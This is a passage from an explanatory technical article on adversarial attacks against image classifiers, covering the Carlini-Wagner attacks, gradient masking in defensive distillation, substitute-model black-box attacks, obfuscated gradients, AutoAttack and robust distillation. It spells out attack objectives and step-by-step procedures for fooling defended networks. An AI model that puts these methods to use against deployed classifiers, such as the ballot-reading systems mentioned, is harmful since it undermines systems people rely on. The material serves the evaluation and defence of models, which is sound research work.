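The probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0 and the second term in this rule disappears. The repaired attack therefore picks the pixel that raises the target class's probability fastest.

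The repaired attack made an MNIST network distilled at T = 100 assign the target class to 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. In the original tests, JSMA had succeeded only 0.45% of the time at that temperature. Carlini and Wagner also verified that the repaired attack worked at other temperatures between 1 and 100.

Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded only 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had modified the attack to work well on distilled networks, so the result doesn't show that distillation makes a network easier to fool. The original JSMA succeeded about 96% to 97% of the time on ordinary MNIST networks. When each network faces the version of JSMA that works best against it, the success rates are nearly the same, which is enough to refute the claim that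 the defence stops this kind of attack.

### The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

Even the repaired JSMA can miss smaller changes, so it says little about how close the nearest adversarial example is. For that, Carlini and Wagner built attacks that minimise the distance directly. Given an image *x* and a target class *t*, the attacker wants the closest image *x′* that the network assigns to *t*, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Gradient methods cannot solve this problem as it stands, because the predicted class does not change gradually. The L2 attack replaces it with a smoother one:

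1. Measure the squared L2 distance between *x′* and *x*.
2. Measure how far the target class is from winning, using the logits Z: f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠t Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, 0).
3. Combine the two into one quantity to minimise, ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where c is a positive constant.
4. Write each pixel of *x′* as ½(tanh(w) + 1), and search over *w* instead of the pixel values.
5. Run gradient descent from the original image and from random points near it.
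6. Repeat with different values of c, chosen by binary search, and keep the closest image that the network assigns to *t*.

The objective in step 2 is the logit margin, which is the highest competing logit minus the target's. If classes A, B and C have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and B is the target, the margin is 4 − 2 = 2. It falls to zero when B's logit equals A's. On a distilled network the margin might be 200 instead of 2, but its gradient is then larger too, and there is no softmax that could round the gradient to zero.

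Carlini and Wagner chose the logit margin as their objective after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 random attempts, and they report the same ranking on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Three of the seven, all based on probabilities, failed on about half of the attempts with random targets. Cross-entropy, which most earlier work had used, always succeeded, but its average distortion was about 25% higher than the logit margin's. These tests used ordinary networks, so the softmax hindered attackers even without distillation.

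The difficulty with the cross-entropy objective is choosing the constant c, which sets how much weight the attack gives to reaching the target class compared with staying close to the original image. If c is too small, the search hardly moves, and if it is too large, the search overshoots the nearest adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit changes almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, so the probability of that class follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. The average gradient of the cross-entropy objective was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore roughly a million times too large by the end. The logit margin avoids this problem because its gradient is much steadier.

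The attacker finds a suitable c by binary search, trying a smaller value after each success and a larger one after each failure. In the comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. On MNIST, the smallest successful c gave a result within 5% of the best result in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. If distillation enlarges the logits so that the margin is 100 times larger, the search can restore the balance with a c 100 times smaller, so the attacker does not need to know the temperature.

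The change of variables in step 4 keeps the pixel values valid. Since tanh(*w*) always lies between −1 and 1, ½(tanh(*w*) + 1) lies between 0 and 1 for any *w*. For example, *w* = 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, and *w* = 2 gives 0.98. An attack could instead clip values to the valid range, but gradient descent can then get stuck. Once a value is well past the limit, small changes to it don't affect the clipped image, so the derivative is zero.

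An image file can store only 256 brightness levels, so the attack's last step rounds each pixel to one of them. If the rounded image no longer fools the network, a further search changes one pixel at a time until the image fools it again. The success rates Carlini and Wagner report are for these rounded images.

### The L0 and L∞ versions

L0 counts changed pixels, and a count has no useful gradient. The L0 attack therefore runs the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. After each success, it multiplies the change to each pixel by the gradient at that pixel, which estimates how much that change contributed. It restores the pixel with the lowest estimate to its original value, freezes it, and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. It stops when the L2 attack fails. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds more. On the ordinary MNIST network with random targets, the new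 attack needed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 for JSMA on the probabilities and 56 for JSMA on the logits.

L∞ depends only on the largest change to any pixel, which causes a different problem. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, gradient descent reduces the first and may let the second grow, then does the reverse, and makes little progress. The L∞ attack instead penalises every change above a limit τ, which starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack lowers τ by 10% and continues from the current image. It stops when it cannot get every change below τ.

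### How much farther did attackers have to go?

Carlini and Wagner ran all three attacks on ordinary networks and on networks distilled at T = 100. The attacks succeeded on 100% of images in every case. The average distances for randomly chosen target classes were:

| Images and distance | Without distillation | With distillation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 19% |
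| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, L0 (pixels) | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

They concluded that distillation had added almost no value. By their account, the L0 and L2 attacks did slightly worse on distilled networks and the L∞ attack did about equally well. That is a fair description of the MNIST results but not of the CIFAR-10 ones, where the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about four fifths. For the hardest target class, the L∞ distance on CIFAR-10 doubled from 0.019 to 0.038. (For the easiest target class it appears to fall from 0.0092 to 0.002, which is probably a misprint. The smallest possible change to an image is 1/255, or about 0.004, and the images that the network already misclassifies, which count as zero, are too few to pull the average that low.)

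The increase makes little practical difference to someone relying on the defence, because the changes an attacker must make are still small. An L∞ distance of 0.023 is about six brightness steps out of 255, up from about three. An L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, would change each value by less than three steps.

The L0 results also contradict the finding by Papernot and colleagues that distillation increased the number of pixels an attack must change on MNIST by 790%. With the easiest target class for each image, as in their estimate, the new L0 attack had to change an average of 8.5 pixels without distillation and 10 with it, an increase of 18%. Ten pixels are about 1.3% of an MNIST image, while Papernot and colleagues had reported 13.79%.

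It is harder to tell whether the remaining gain on CIFAR-10 is real. Carlini and Wagner do not report how much these averages vary between training runs. The average could also rise because the search works less well on distilled networks.

Evidence that defensive distillation improves robustness also comes from CLEVER, a score that does not depend on any attack. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to estimate a lower bound on the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. CLEVER divides the predicted class's lead over another class by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink near the image, and takes the smallest result over all the other classes. If the lead is a difference between logits, making every logit 100 times larger multiplies both the lead and the rate by 100, so inflated logits alone cannot raise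 the score. Weng and colleagues report that networks with defensive distillation score higher. But CLEVER estimates the fastest rate from a sample of nearby points, and if the sample misses a faster one, the score is too high. The results therefore suggest, but do not prove, that distillation pushes adversarial examples somewhat farther away.

### Does a higher temperature help at all?

If higher temperatures made networks more robust, adversarial examples should lie farther from the original inputs as temperature rises. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and measured the mean L2 distance to adversarial examples with random targets. Distance had practically no correlation with temperature (−0.05), although temperature did affect whether JSMA could find adversarial examples.

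The result also suggests that the 25% increase in L2 distance on MNIST did not come from the high temperature. It may have come from training on soft labels, or from chance differences between training runs. However, the experiment covered only MNIST, so it does not explain the larger increase on CIFAR-10.

### The fast gradient sign puzzle

One result did not fit the diagnosis. The fast gradient sign method at first fails on distilled networks because the gradients are almost always zero. Dividing the logits by T should fix this, but Carlini and Wagner report that the defence still worked after the division, and say they could not explain why. They cite Papernot and McDaniel's technical report, but that report does not mention dividing the logits.

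Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, offered a partial explanation. They argue that distillation removes the gradient for untargeted attacks but not for targeted ones. In the two-class example, the logits are 400 for the correct class A and 0 for B. An untargeted attack tries to raise −log p_A, whose derivatives with respect to the two logits are p_A − 1 and p_B, which both round to zero. A targeted attack tries to lower −log p_B, whose derivatives are p_A and p_B − 1, which round to 1 and −1. This gradient remains large because the network's confidence in A gives it a very large error with respect to B.

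Katzir and Elovici report that a single targeted gradient sign step is enough to get past defensive distillation, so an attacker would not need a sophisticated method or a rescaled softmax. They also claim that no defence can block targeted attacks without making the network unable to learn, because training uses the same gradients. This argument applies at most to defences that work by removing gradients. Adversarial training, for example, leaves the gradients in place and tries to make larger changes to the input necessary.

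The explanation does not resolve the puzzle, because Carlini and Wagner define their fast gradient sign attack with a target class. According to Katzir and Elovici, such an attack should have worked even before the division. The two teams may have computed the cross-entropy differently, which could explain why only one found a vanishing gradient, though neither discusses this. Mathematically, p_B cancels out of the derivative of −log p_B, but a program that computes the softmax first may round p_B to zero before it can cancel.

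The targeted version of the attack was weak to begin with. On Carlini and Wagner's ordinary MNIST network, it reached random targets in only 42% of attempts and never reached the hardest ones. That weakness would not explain why the attack still failed on a distilled network after its logits were rescaled, because that network should have been about as vulnerable as the ordinary one.

Dividing the logits does make a closely related attack work against another defence. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps like those of the fast gradient sign method and, after each one, keeps the image within a permitted distance of the original. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD on a defended CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every input value. The attack was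 ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. The failure that Carlini and Wagner saw after the same correction therefore still lacks a good explanation.

### High temperatures without a teacher

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained networks of the kind missing from the original tests, with hard labels and a high temperature but no distillation. They attacked them at T = 1 with 20 steps of PGD and with a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and limited both to an L∞ distance of 8/255. For a common image classifier, ResNet50, trained on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

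| Training temperature | No attack (%) | PGD (%) | Carlini-Wagner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 19.19 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 | 37.32 |

At T = 100, PGD hardly reduced the network's accuracy, while the Carlini-Wagner attack still fooled it on most images. Defensive distillation shows the same pattern, but this network was trained without a teacher or soft labels. The result strongly suggests that the high training temperature alone was enough to stop the early attacks.

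Xuan and colleagues describe the resistance to PGD as a surprising benefit of high temperatures. They ran the attacks at T = 1 to avoid weakening the gradients, but the softmax of a network with inflated logits saturates at that setting. They concede that these networks are not robust to targeted attacks, which agrees with Katzir and Elovici's analysis. The rise in accuracy from 19.19% to 37.32% under the Carlini-Wagner attack may reflect a small real gain like the one on distilled CIFAR-10 networks. But on the network trained at T = 1, that attack left 19.19% of images correctly classified while PGD left none, so it probably missed adversarial examples on the network trained at T = 100 as well.

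### Rescaling the logits in later attacks

Attackers now have several ways to correct for the size of the logits. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a version of PGD that multiplies the logits by 10, instead of dividing them, to strengthen the gradients of a network trained with a form of adversarial training. This again leaves the predicted class unchanged.

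Croce and Hein point out that even the logit margin depends on the size of the logits, so a defender could in principle rescale them so much that gradients vanish again. Their alternative divides the margin by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits, which cancels any factor common to all the logits. Yu and colleagues keep the cross-entropy but first divide each image's logits by the gap between the two largest, then multiply them by a factor chosen to minimise rounding error. Neither method requires the attacker to know the defender's training temperature.

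## What is gradient masking, and did a revised defence avoid it?

A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker but leaves adversarial examples close to the original inputs. Defensive distillation does this by saturating the softmax. Carlini and Wagner got round it by working with the distilled network's logits. An attacker can also succeed without seeing inside the network, by making adversarial examples for a different model and using them on the distilled one. In 2017 Papernot and McDaniel revised the defence to withstand both approaches. They removed the high temperature that had caused the problem, but their tests were too limited to show that the new version avoids gradient masking altogether.

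### Attacking through a substitute

Inflated logits make a distilled network's gradients unusable, but whether an altered image fools the network depends only on the class the network predicts. An attacker who cannot use the target's gradients can therefore look for another model that makes similar predictions and has usable gradients.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave gradient masking its name and built an attack of this kind. Their attacker can submit images to the target and see the predicted class, but nothing else:

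1. Collect a few images of the kind the target classifies, such as ten of each digit.
2. Submit them to the target and record the class it predicts for each.
3. Train a substitute network on these labels.
4. Compute how each pixel affects the substitute's output for the recorded class, move every pixel a small step in the direction of that derivative's sign, and add the new images to the collection.
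5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
6. Make adversarial examples for the substitute and use them against the target.

Each round doubles the collection, so 100 starting images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. When the researchers added random noise in step 4 instead, the substitute failed to learn.

They tried the attack on commercial services that had trained digit classifiers for them. After 800 queries, and with every pixel moved by 0.3, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's 88.94%. These services did not offer defensive distillation, so Papernot and colleagues trained their own distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they applied it directly to these networks. When they applied it to a substitute, the resulting images fooled the distilled network at every temperature.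 (They plot the success rates for this test but do not state them as percentages.)

The attack is itself a form of distillation, with the target as teacher, the substitute as student, and hard labels instead of soft ones. The substitute learns roughly where the target's decisions change, but ordinary training leaves its gradients unmasked.

The same researchers ran the attack on MNIST networks with adversarial training, which had learned from fast gradient sign examples of a fixed step size. Their results show how to recognise masking:

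| Step size in training | Step size in attack | Success of direct attack (%) | Success through substitute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12 | 38.54 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29 | 71.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56 | 10.30 |

An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so a direct attack should never do worse than an indirect one that uses a substitute model. The direct attack did much worse against the networks trained with small steps, which suggests their gradients were misleading. The substitute had little or no advantage against the networks trained with larger steps, but that doesn't prove those networks are robust, because every attack in the table takes only one step.

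### High-confidence adversarial examples

Carlini and Wagner also attacked distilled networks through another model, but without querying the target. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a second one. An example that barely crosses the first network's class boundary may not cross the second's, so they replaced the lower limit of 0 in their L2 attack's objective with −κ, where κ is a confidence setting. With κ = 20, the target class's logit must exceed the largest other logit by at least 20, rather than only match it.

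Distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it. Between two ordinary networks, each trained on half of the data, the share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled at T = 100, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40.

This test measured how often examples transferred but not how much the images had changed, and the changes may have been large. The logits of Carlini and Wagner's ordinary MNIST network had an average L1 norm of only 5.8. One class's logit cannot exceed another's by more than the L1 norm, so a lead of 40 is far more than the network gives a typical digit.

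Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence should show that high-confidence examples fail to transfer to it. Some defences do resist transfer. In *RobustBlack* (2024), the best transferred attack on the strongest defended ImageNet classifier succeeded only 12.5% of the time, even with a substitute that was itself robust. (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.)

### The revised defence

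Papernot and McDaniel's revision still trains two networks in turn, but the first network now passes on something different. In the original defence it supplied probabilities for all the classes. In the revision it supplies a measure of its own uncertainty about each training image:

1. Train the first network on hard labels at T = 1, using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons.
2. Leave dropout on and run each training image through the network N times. The logits differ from pass to pass because different neurons are missing.
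3. Measure how much the logits vary, and build a new label from the correct class and this variation.
4. Train a second network on the new labels at T = 1, with one extra output for an outlier class, and deploy it at T = 1.

The uncertainty for an image *x* is the squared distance of the logits from their mean, summed over the classes and averaged over the passes:

σ(x) = (1/N) · Σₘ Σⱼ (zⱼᵐ(x) − z̄ⱼ(x))²

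For example, if two passes give logits of (4, 0) and (2, 0), the mean is (3, 0). Each pass differs from the mean by 1 in the first class, so σ = 1.

The new label divides the probability between only two classes. If *u* is the image's σ divided by the largest σ in the training set, then:

- the correct class gets 1 − αu
- the outlier class gets αu
- every other class gets 0

Papernot and McDaniel set α to 0.9. An image with a fifth of the maximum uncertainty gets 0.82 for its correct class and 0.18 for the outlier class. The most uncertain image gets 0.1 and 0.9, so the second network learns to treat it as an outlier. They hoped the network would also assign adversarial examples to the outlier class, since those lie far from the training images. The original argument for soft labels was that they show which digits resemble each other, but these labels leave that information out.

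The last change is an extra term in the second network's loss, meant to counter the very small changes that optimisation attacks find:

−γ · max(maxⱼ≠l,n zⱼ(x) − zₗ(x), M)

Here *l* is the correct class, *n* is the outlier class, γ is 0.0005 and M is 40. (M replaces the original formula's κ, which is a different constant from the κ in the attack.) The signs are probably a misprint. When the network classifies an image correctly, the difference between the logits is negative, so the maximum is always 40 and the term has no effect on training. A version that fits the term's stated purpose is γ · max(maxⱼ≠l,n zⱼ(x) − zₗ(x), −M), which lowers the loss as the correct class extends its lead over the other digits, up to a lead of 40. This would reverse the Carlini-Wagner objective, because training would widen the margin that the attack tries to close.

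### Results on MNIST

The revised network classified 97.28% of unaltered MNIST test images correctly, compared with 98.41% for the same architecture without the defence. It assigned fewer than 1% of unaltered images to the outlier class.

Papernot and McDaniel ran three white-box attacks: the fast gradient method, JSMA, and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's, which they call AdaDelta. These succeeded against the undefended network 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time, respectively. They counted the revised defence as successful if the network assigned an altered image to its original class or to the outlier class.

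By that standard, the defence handled a large share of the fast gradient and JSMA examples with an L2 distance below 4. On an MNIST image, a distance of 4 equals changing every pixel by about 0.14, or turning 16 pixels from black to white. Above a distance of 5, the changes began to erase the original digit or draw another one over it. AdaDelta could still get past the defence with κ between 2 and 2.5, which Papernot and McDaniel call an evasion window.

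Results improved with more dropout passes up to about 20, then levelled off. With a higher α, the model caught more adversarial examples, but at 1.0 and above it also assigned more ordinary digits to the outlier class.

### Did the revision avoid masking?

Papernot and McDaniel tested for gradient masking by transferring attacks from other networks with the same architecture and training data. Some of these networks were undefended, and others used the revised defence. If the defence had only hidden its gradients, the transferred attacks should have succeeded more often than direct ones. They succeeded about as often, and the defended network put somewhat more of the transferred examples in the outlier class. Papernot and McDaniel concluded that the revised defence is less likely to suffer from gradient masking, but described their evaluation as preliminary.

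The comparison is useful evidence, but direct and transferred attacks can also have similar success rates because both are weak. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, found that two black-box attacks made four other defences look safer than they were. Their own attack succeeded against the same defences by training a substitute model to match the target's logits on noisy copies of each image. The noise often left the predicted class unchanged, but the logits still showed how the target's scores changed near the image.

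The outlier class may also have diverted the fast gradient attack from the wrong digits. Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 0.95 for the correct digit, 0.05 for the outlier class and almost nothing for the other digits. The quickest way to lower the correct digit's probability is then to move the image towards the outlier class, where it counts as detected. Papernot and McDaniel chose a wrong digit as the target for JSMA and AdaDelta, but mention no target for the fast gradient method. If that attack was untargeted, some of its failures may be due to the lack of a target and not the network's robustness. An adaptive attack, designed for this defence, would try to make a particular wrong digit more probable than every other class, including the outlier class.

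The upper end of the evasion window is also odd. A higher κ requires the network under attack to misclassify the image more decisively, so a search that works at 2.5 should not normally start producing harmless images at 3. The search may have failed above 2.5, unless that was the highest setting they tried.

Keeping T at 1 removes the original cause of the inflated logits. However, the extra loss term seems to encourage a logit lead of 40 over the other digits, which would push their probabilities down to about 10⁻¹⁸ even at T = 1. Papernot and McDaniel do not report how large the leads became.

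Later re-evaluations of many defences do not settle whether the revised defence avoided gradient masking. It is not among the nine defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and it does not appear in the main results of Croce and Hein. The evidence for its robustness therefore comes mainly from its designers' own tests, which used one simple image dataset and three existing attacks.

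### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018, designers of defences routinely tested them with strong attacks that take many small steps, and several defences seemed to survive. Athalye and colleagues found that many of them had made gradients useless by design, and called the result obfuscated gradients. They distinguished three kinds and gave a way round each:

| Kind | Cause | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
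| Shattered gradients | An operation has no derivative, or a numerical error makes the derivative wrong | Use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | The defence changes the input or the network at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | The defence runs a long chain of computations | Search over a different variable that avoids the chain |

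Defensive distillation is closest to the first kind, because rounding makes its gradients disappear. In this scheme, "vanishing" refers only to gradients lost in very deep computations.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is the method for attacking defences with shattered gradients. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A pixel of 0.43 becomes 0.4, and tiny changes to it have no effect, so the derivative of the rounding is zero. BPDA still rounds the pixel when computing the prediction, but treats rounding as if it left the pixel unchanged when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to an adversarial example.

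Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, without changing images more than each defence had claimed to withstand. The other two defences used adversarial training. One of them, a CIFAR-10 network, still classified 47% of images correctly under attack.

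They also listed five signs that an evaluation may be suffering from masked gradients:

- Attacks with one step do better than attacks with many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks do not reach 100% success even with no limit on the change.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

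The substitute attack had already revealed the second sign in distilled networks. The original JSMA tests could not have revealed the third or fifth, because they capped every attack at 112 features. None of these signs proves masking by itself, and Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may miss some cases.

### A loss that ignores the size of the logits

Many evaluations failed for more ordinary reasons, such as a badly chosen step size or an unsuitable objective. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers could run a strong test without tuning it for each defence. It combines four attacks and counts the model as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps, halve them when progress slows, and continue from the best image so far. FAB looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and Square Attack uses random search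 and needs no gradients.

One of the PGD attacks uses cross-entropy and the other uses Croce and Hein's rescaled logit margin, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its untargeted form, for an image whose correct class is *y*, it is:

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The attack is designed to raise this value, which is between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the input correctly and positive otherwise.

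Suppose the correct class is A and the logits for A, B and C are 4, 2 and 0. The DLR is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = −0.5. If the network multiplies all its logits by 100, it becomes −(400 − 200)/(400 − 0), which is still −0.5. The other common objectives change:

| Objective | Logits (4, 2, 0) | Logits (400, 200, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.143 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| Logit margin (B − A) | −2 | −200 |
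| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The gradient of the DLR with respect to the pixels also stays the same, so inflating a network's logits alone cannot mask it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. All but one had lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while PGD with the untargeted DLR loss left 0.49% and the targeted version left none. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test that a new defence should pass before its designers claim robustness.

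### Does the mistake still happen?

Researchers still publish defences that mask gradients, and AutoAttack does not always detect them. One example is Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. It appeared to withstand AutoAttack, and its gradients produced image changes that people could interpret, which many researchers associate with real robustness.

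Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack could find adversarial examples that certainly existed. They retrained the network's last layer so that every test image had one nearby, and the attack passed this check only 60% of the time. They then replaced the rule that combined the predictions with a simple average, made adversarial examples for this simplified model, and used them against the original. Adding further standard techniques lowered its accuracy step by step, with an L∞ limit of 8/255:

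| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| With transfer from the simplified model | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| With gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With more steps and a better objective | 11.3 | 13.8 |

(CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.)

The first version of the attackers' report overstated the damage because a bug let the attack change images by up to ten times the permitted amount. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

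*Keep It Real* (2025) re-evaluated classifiers that compress and reconstruct each image to try to remove adversarial changes, and found both gradient masking and apparent robustness among them. One compression model, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that computed gradients through it, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and under BPDA. Another, designed to produce more realistic images, kept most of its accuracy. White-box PGD was the most effective attack on that model or close to it, as expected when gradients are useful, although BPDA sometimes did better when the attacker could make larger changes.

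Gradient masking can also occur without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard white-box attacks on their three convolutional networks did not reach 100% success, even with no limit on how much the image could be changed, because numerical errors had set gradients to zero. These networks were trained without the high temperature or second round of training used in defensive distillation.

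The DLR cannot be used directly here because it needs a third-largest logit and the task has only two classes. Dividing by the gap between the two logits instead would give −1 for every correctly classified image, so the gradient would be zero. Mahmood and colleagues therefore modified the DLR into a loss close to the untargeted Carlini-Wagner objective, which overcame the gradient masking. Printing and scanning the altered ballots weakened the attacks considerably, but some remained strong enough to change the result of a close race.

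Breaking a published defence still takes work, even with known techniques. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do it on their own. The agent that did best on simplified, homework-style defences broke 75% of them but only 13% of real ones. An agent with a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These results are from early 2025 models, so they probably understate what current systems can do.

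The same mistake has appeared in research on model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct a network's training data. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), researchers developed defences that alter the gradients an attack depends on, but kept testing them with fixed attacks and settings. Some of the privacy they reported may therefore exist only because those particular attacks failed.

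## Can distillation pass on robustness from an adversarially trained teacher?

Experiments since 2019 support the claim that distillation can pass on robustness a teacher already has. They do not support the stronger claim of Papernot and colleagues, who expected defensive distillation to create robustness even though neither of its two networks trains on adversarial examples. A student can inherit much of an adversarially trained teacher's robustness, especially if the student also trains on altered images, but some of the most robust teachers produce weak students.

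### Distillation on unaltered images

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, tested both claims on CIFAR-10. They trained students only on unaltered images, with soft labels from either an ordinary or an adversarially trained teacher, and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD and an L∞ limit of 8/255:

| Teacher | Student | Teacher under attack (%) | Student, no attack (%) | Student under attack (%) |
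|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 0.0 | 94.92 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 44.46 | 76.13 | 40.13 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | 44.46 | 76.86 | 38.21 |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet | MobileNetV2 | 45.75 | 92.49 | 5.46 |
| WideResNet trained with TRADES | MobileNetV2 | 56.61 | 85.6 | 21.69 |

ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet are standard image classifiers. MobileNetV2 is a compact one, with about 5% of the WideResNet's parameters. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises a network for giving different predictions on an image and its altered copy.

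The ordinary teacher's student had no robustness, although it trained at a temperature of 30, and PGD needed no correction for inflated logits. This is probably because Goldblum and colleagues, like Hinton and colleagues, raised the temperature only after training the teacher. The student then learns to match logits of ordinary size, so its softmax does not saturate when the temperature returns to 1.

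The students of the robust ResNet-18 kept most of its robustness without being trained on adversarial examples. Temperature had little effect on the MobileNetV2 student, whose accuracy under attack was 35.44% at T = 1 and 38.65% at T = 100. Hard labels had a much larger effect. A hard-label weight of 1% in the training loss reduced the student's accuracy under attack from 38.21% to 28.36%, and a weight of 5% reduced it to 9.65%.

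This kind of transfer is unreliable. The two WideResNets were at least as robust as the ResNet-18 but passed on much less robustness to their students. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet with 28.36% accuracy under attack produced a student with 1.30%.

### Adversarially robust distillation

Training on unaltered images teaches the student to match its teacher at those images, but does not control what the student does a short distance away. Goldblum and colleagues therefore combined distillation with adversarial training in a method they called adversarially robust distillation (ARD). For each batch of training images, it works as follows:

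1. Use PGD to find a small change to each image that makes the student's error as large as possible.
2. Give the teacher the original image and the student the altered one.
3. Adjust the student's weights to bring its output closer to the teacher's.

If *p* is the teacher's probabilities and *q* the student's, both at temperature T, the student minimises:

α · T² · KL(q(x + δ), p(x)) + (1 − α) · CE(q(x), y)

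where δ maximises CE(q(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

CE is the cross-entropy with the correct label *y*, and α balances imitating the teacher against fitting the hard labels. Goldblum and colleagues usually set α to 1, which removes the cross-entropy term. The search for δ is the inner maximisation, which defensive distillation lacks.

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.7 to "cat" and 0.2 to "dog" for a photograph of a cat. PGD alters the photograph until the student assigns a higher probability to "dog" than to "cat". Training then pushes the student's output for the altered photograph back towards 0.7 and 0.2.

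A MobileNetV2 student distilled from the TRADES-trained WideResNet with ARD had 50.42% accuracy under attack, compared with 21.69% when distilled on unaltered images and 46.90% when adversarially trained without a teacher. The ARD student also beat the adversarially trained one against 1,000 steps of PGD (49.98% versus 46.51%). On CIFAR-100, the ARD student reached 27.64%, close to its teacher's 28.36%. ARD took about 41 hours on one graphics processor, as long as ordinary adversarial training, while distillation on unaltered images took about 5.

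Goldblum and colleagues also ran ARD with ordinary teachers, which separates the teacher's contribution from that of training on adversarially altered images. A MobileNetV2 student reached 44.61% accuracy under attack with an ordinary ResNet-18 as teacher, and 50.22% with an adversarially trained teacher. The ordinary teacher had no robustness to pass on and was slightly worse than no teacher, so the 44.61% must have come from training on altered images. The robust teacher added less than 6 points.

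The student's robustness also depends on which image the teacher labels. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) reports that students of ordinary teachers keep some robustness if the teacher labels the original image. They lose it with a method that has the teacher label the altered image, presumably because the same alteration fools the teacher. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) likewise describes adversarial training as the real source of robustness and distillation as an efficient way to transfer it.

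### What robust soft labels add

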